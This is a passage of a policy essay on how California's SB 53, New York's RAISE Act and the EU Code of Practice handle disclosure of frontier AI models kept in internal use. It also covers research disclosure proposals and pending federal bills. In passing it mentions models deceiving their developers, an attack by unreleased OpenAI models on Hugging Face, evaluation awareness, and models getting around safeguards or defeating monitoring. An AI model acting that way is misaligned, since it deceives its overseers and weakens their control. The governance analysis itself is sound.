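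The EU asks for much more detail. Companies can comply with its AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. That is a tenth of California's threshold.

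Companies that follow the Code give the EU's AI Office two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes the company's general approach to handling risk. A Model Report covers a particular model and includes test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and an account of how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes abilities that several definitions of AGI also depend on: learning new tasks, planning over long periods, working autonomously and automating AI research.

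The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, but the AI Office might learn something about an unreleased model from documents about other models. In its Framework, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. In its report on a public model, it must also describe in general terms how more advanced models may differ from that one. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable public models at least every six months.

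| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, from January 1, 2027 | Yes, for companies that choose it |
| Which officials get the information | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| When | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the lab sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Framework: within five business days of approval. Model Report: by market launch |
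| Detail on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | Framework: general methods and forecasts. Model Report: tests, samples and uses |
| What the public gets | The framework, and a report once third parties can use the model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Where labs may withhold trade secrets | In published documents | In published documents | In published summaries, but not in the AI Office's copies |
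| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### Where research ends and deployment begins

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces a shared weakness in these rules to ordinary product law, which assumes that a company develops a product, finishes it and then sells it. An AI agent that runs experiments to help develop its successor is both a research project and a working tool, and it may never be sold.

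In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models at all. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. They also point out that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, and that the Act's recitals treat a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Labs generally have to build a model into a system before staff can use it for real work, because the model needs tools and access to the company's code.

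By this reasoning, the lab should owe the AI Office a full Model Report. Yet Kwon and Casper also write that officials mainly get the Framework for purely internal systems, because the Model Report depends on a market launch. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and nobody has tested the question. Their argument also concerns use inside the EU, so a lab that kept the model from its European staff would have another reason to say it owed nothing.

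The American laws have no general research exemption for companies. They require a lab's framework to describe how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally, but they don't define that word. Kwon and Casper object that it could refer to hours of use, the number of users or how much the company relies on the results. The problem is real but narrower than they suggest, because the quarterly summaries cover any assessment of risk from internal use, extensive or not. Still, a lab that decides its use isn't yet extensive and puts off the assessment may have nothing to summarize.

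Labs also change their internal models all the time. A lab might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to other agents. If the lab considers each change minor, it doesn't have to make a new disclosure, even if the model is far more capable by March.

Officials have no independent way to find out about an unreleased model, because customers and rivals can't use it and notice what it can do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but that wouldn't help much unless they already knew which developer to ask. New York's register will list the companies, but not their models.

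Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, or on a number that is harder to dispute, such as the total computing a lab has used to run it. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's training threshold. A lab running a vast number of AI researchers on 50,000 Blackwell chips at 25% of their peak speed would reach it in about 37 days. But the 530 older H100s that Benjamin Todd estimates could replace Anthropic's whole staff would take about 24 years at the same utilization, so the rule would miss a lab that had replaced its employees with AI.

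### A model that never leaves the building

A hypothetical lab has offices in San Francisco and New York and sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter. On January 4, 2027, it finishes a model that can do most office work. By the end of the month, 3,000 employees use the model all day, and it runs most of the lab's experiments. The lab has no plans to release it, as with Anthropic's Model 2.

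On January 4, the lab does not have to tell California or New York anything about the new model. Before the rollout, it must review the risks internally, following its own published procedure. Officials in both states get their summaries on March 31, 12 weeks after the model was ready. By then, at METR's latest doubling time, the best models' time horizons would have grown by about 70%.

Neither law requires the summary to give the model's name, its test scores or the jobs it now does. It could be a few pages on weapons, hacking and loss of control that conclude the safeguards are adequate. Even an official who read it carefully might not realize that the lab had a system many people would call AGI. The public would learn nothing until the lab announced the model, gave it to a customer or had a leak.

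An accident might reveal an unreleased model sooner, depending on which law applies. California requires companies to report only incidents that involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A company might therefore not have to report an attack like the one OpenAI's unreleased models made on Hugging Face. Under the EU Code, a company has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cyberattack, and Kwon and Casper read this duty as covering models that are never released.

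SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a lab and a federal agency, so a lab building a secret system for the federal government might not have to tell California about it.

### The White House accord

No federal law requires labs to disclose unreleased models, but six companies have made voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI, so the accord's name isn't a claim about what the companies' models can do.

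According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027.

An auditor with access to a lab's records could find an unreleased model that no official knew about. The auditor's contract would determine whether anyone else heard of it. As the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show, little of an outsider's evidence may reach the public. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps anger from the White House, but the accord itself imposes no fine.

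### What the bills in Congress would add

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the summaries in California and New York would continue.

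Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A lab that never planned a release would have no reason to apply, so the requirement might encourage labs to keep their best models internal. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and the information it produced about unreleased models would depend largely on which ones the new regulator could evaluate.

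The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most to reveal a hidden system, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and officials could hardly enforce that limit without measuring internal models. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

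### What researchers think labs should report

Even evaluators inside a lab would need to know what to ask. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions in four categories. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too.

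| Category | What the lab would report | What it would show about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on a few tests of research and coding, and their share of internal computing | How large the lab's lead is |
| Usage | Which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | How much of the research AI has taken over |
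| Safeguards | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and results on evaluation awareness | Whether the test scores are trustworthy |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, responses to bad behavior, and who has access | Little about ability, though the number of users shows how many people could reveal a secret |

Labs publish system cards only when they release something, so Charnock and colleagues want a separate report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If labs won't answer everything, the researchers would start with four questions: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, what bad behavior the lab watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process gets expert review.

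Outsiders would learn more about hidden AGI from an honest answer to the question about abilities than from anything the laws now require. But Charnock and colleagues chose their questions with safety in mind, and some of what they left out matters more for detecting AGI. They considered asking about the length of the tasks that internal models do, but gave it lower priority. They also acknowledge that the coding and research tests they recommend may be close to saturation.

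### Whether disclosure would help rivals

Labs have reasonable objections to wider disclosure. Rivals could learn about a major training run long before the resulting model came out. If one lab reported that it had moved most of its chips from serving customers to internal research, the others might feel they had to do the same, which would speed up the race between them. Details of safeguards could help hackers, or the models themselves, get around them. A lab that had to publish unflattering findings might also stop looking for them.

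Charnock and colleagues reply that labs can give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators and publish only a general summary, sometimes after a delay. Labs could report computing figures in relative terms, which would show growth without revealing the number of chips. Governments already handle comparable secrets. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit detailed trial plans before testing begins. Labs also disclose this kind of information when it suits them, as OpenAI did about its next big training run and Anthropic did about the pace of its research.

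Confidential reports avoid most of the harm from informing rivals. They work less well as a check on the labs, because neither California's law nor New York's gives officials an independent way to verify a lab's summary. Charnock and colleagues think labs have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That risk would deter a lie better than it would deter a vague summary, which can be accurate and still leave out the most important facts.

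The public could learn something from these reports without learning any lab's secrets. From 2027, California must publish anonymized totals of the safety incidents it reviews. The legislature could also require labs to estimate in their summaries how far their internal models are ahead of their best public one, and have the state publish how many labs reported a lead of more than six months. There are so few frontier labs that rivals might guess which lab had such a model, but people would at least know that one existed and could ask their representatives what the state planned to do about it.
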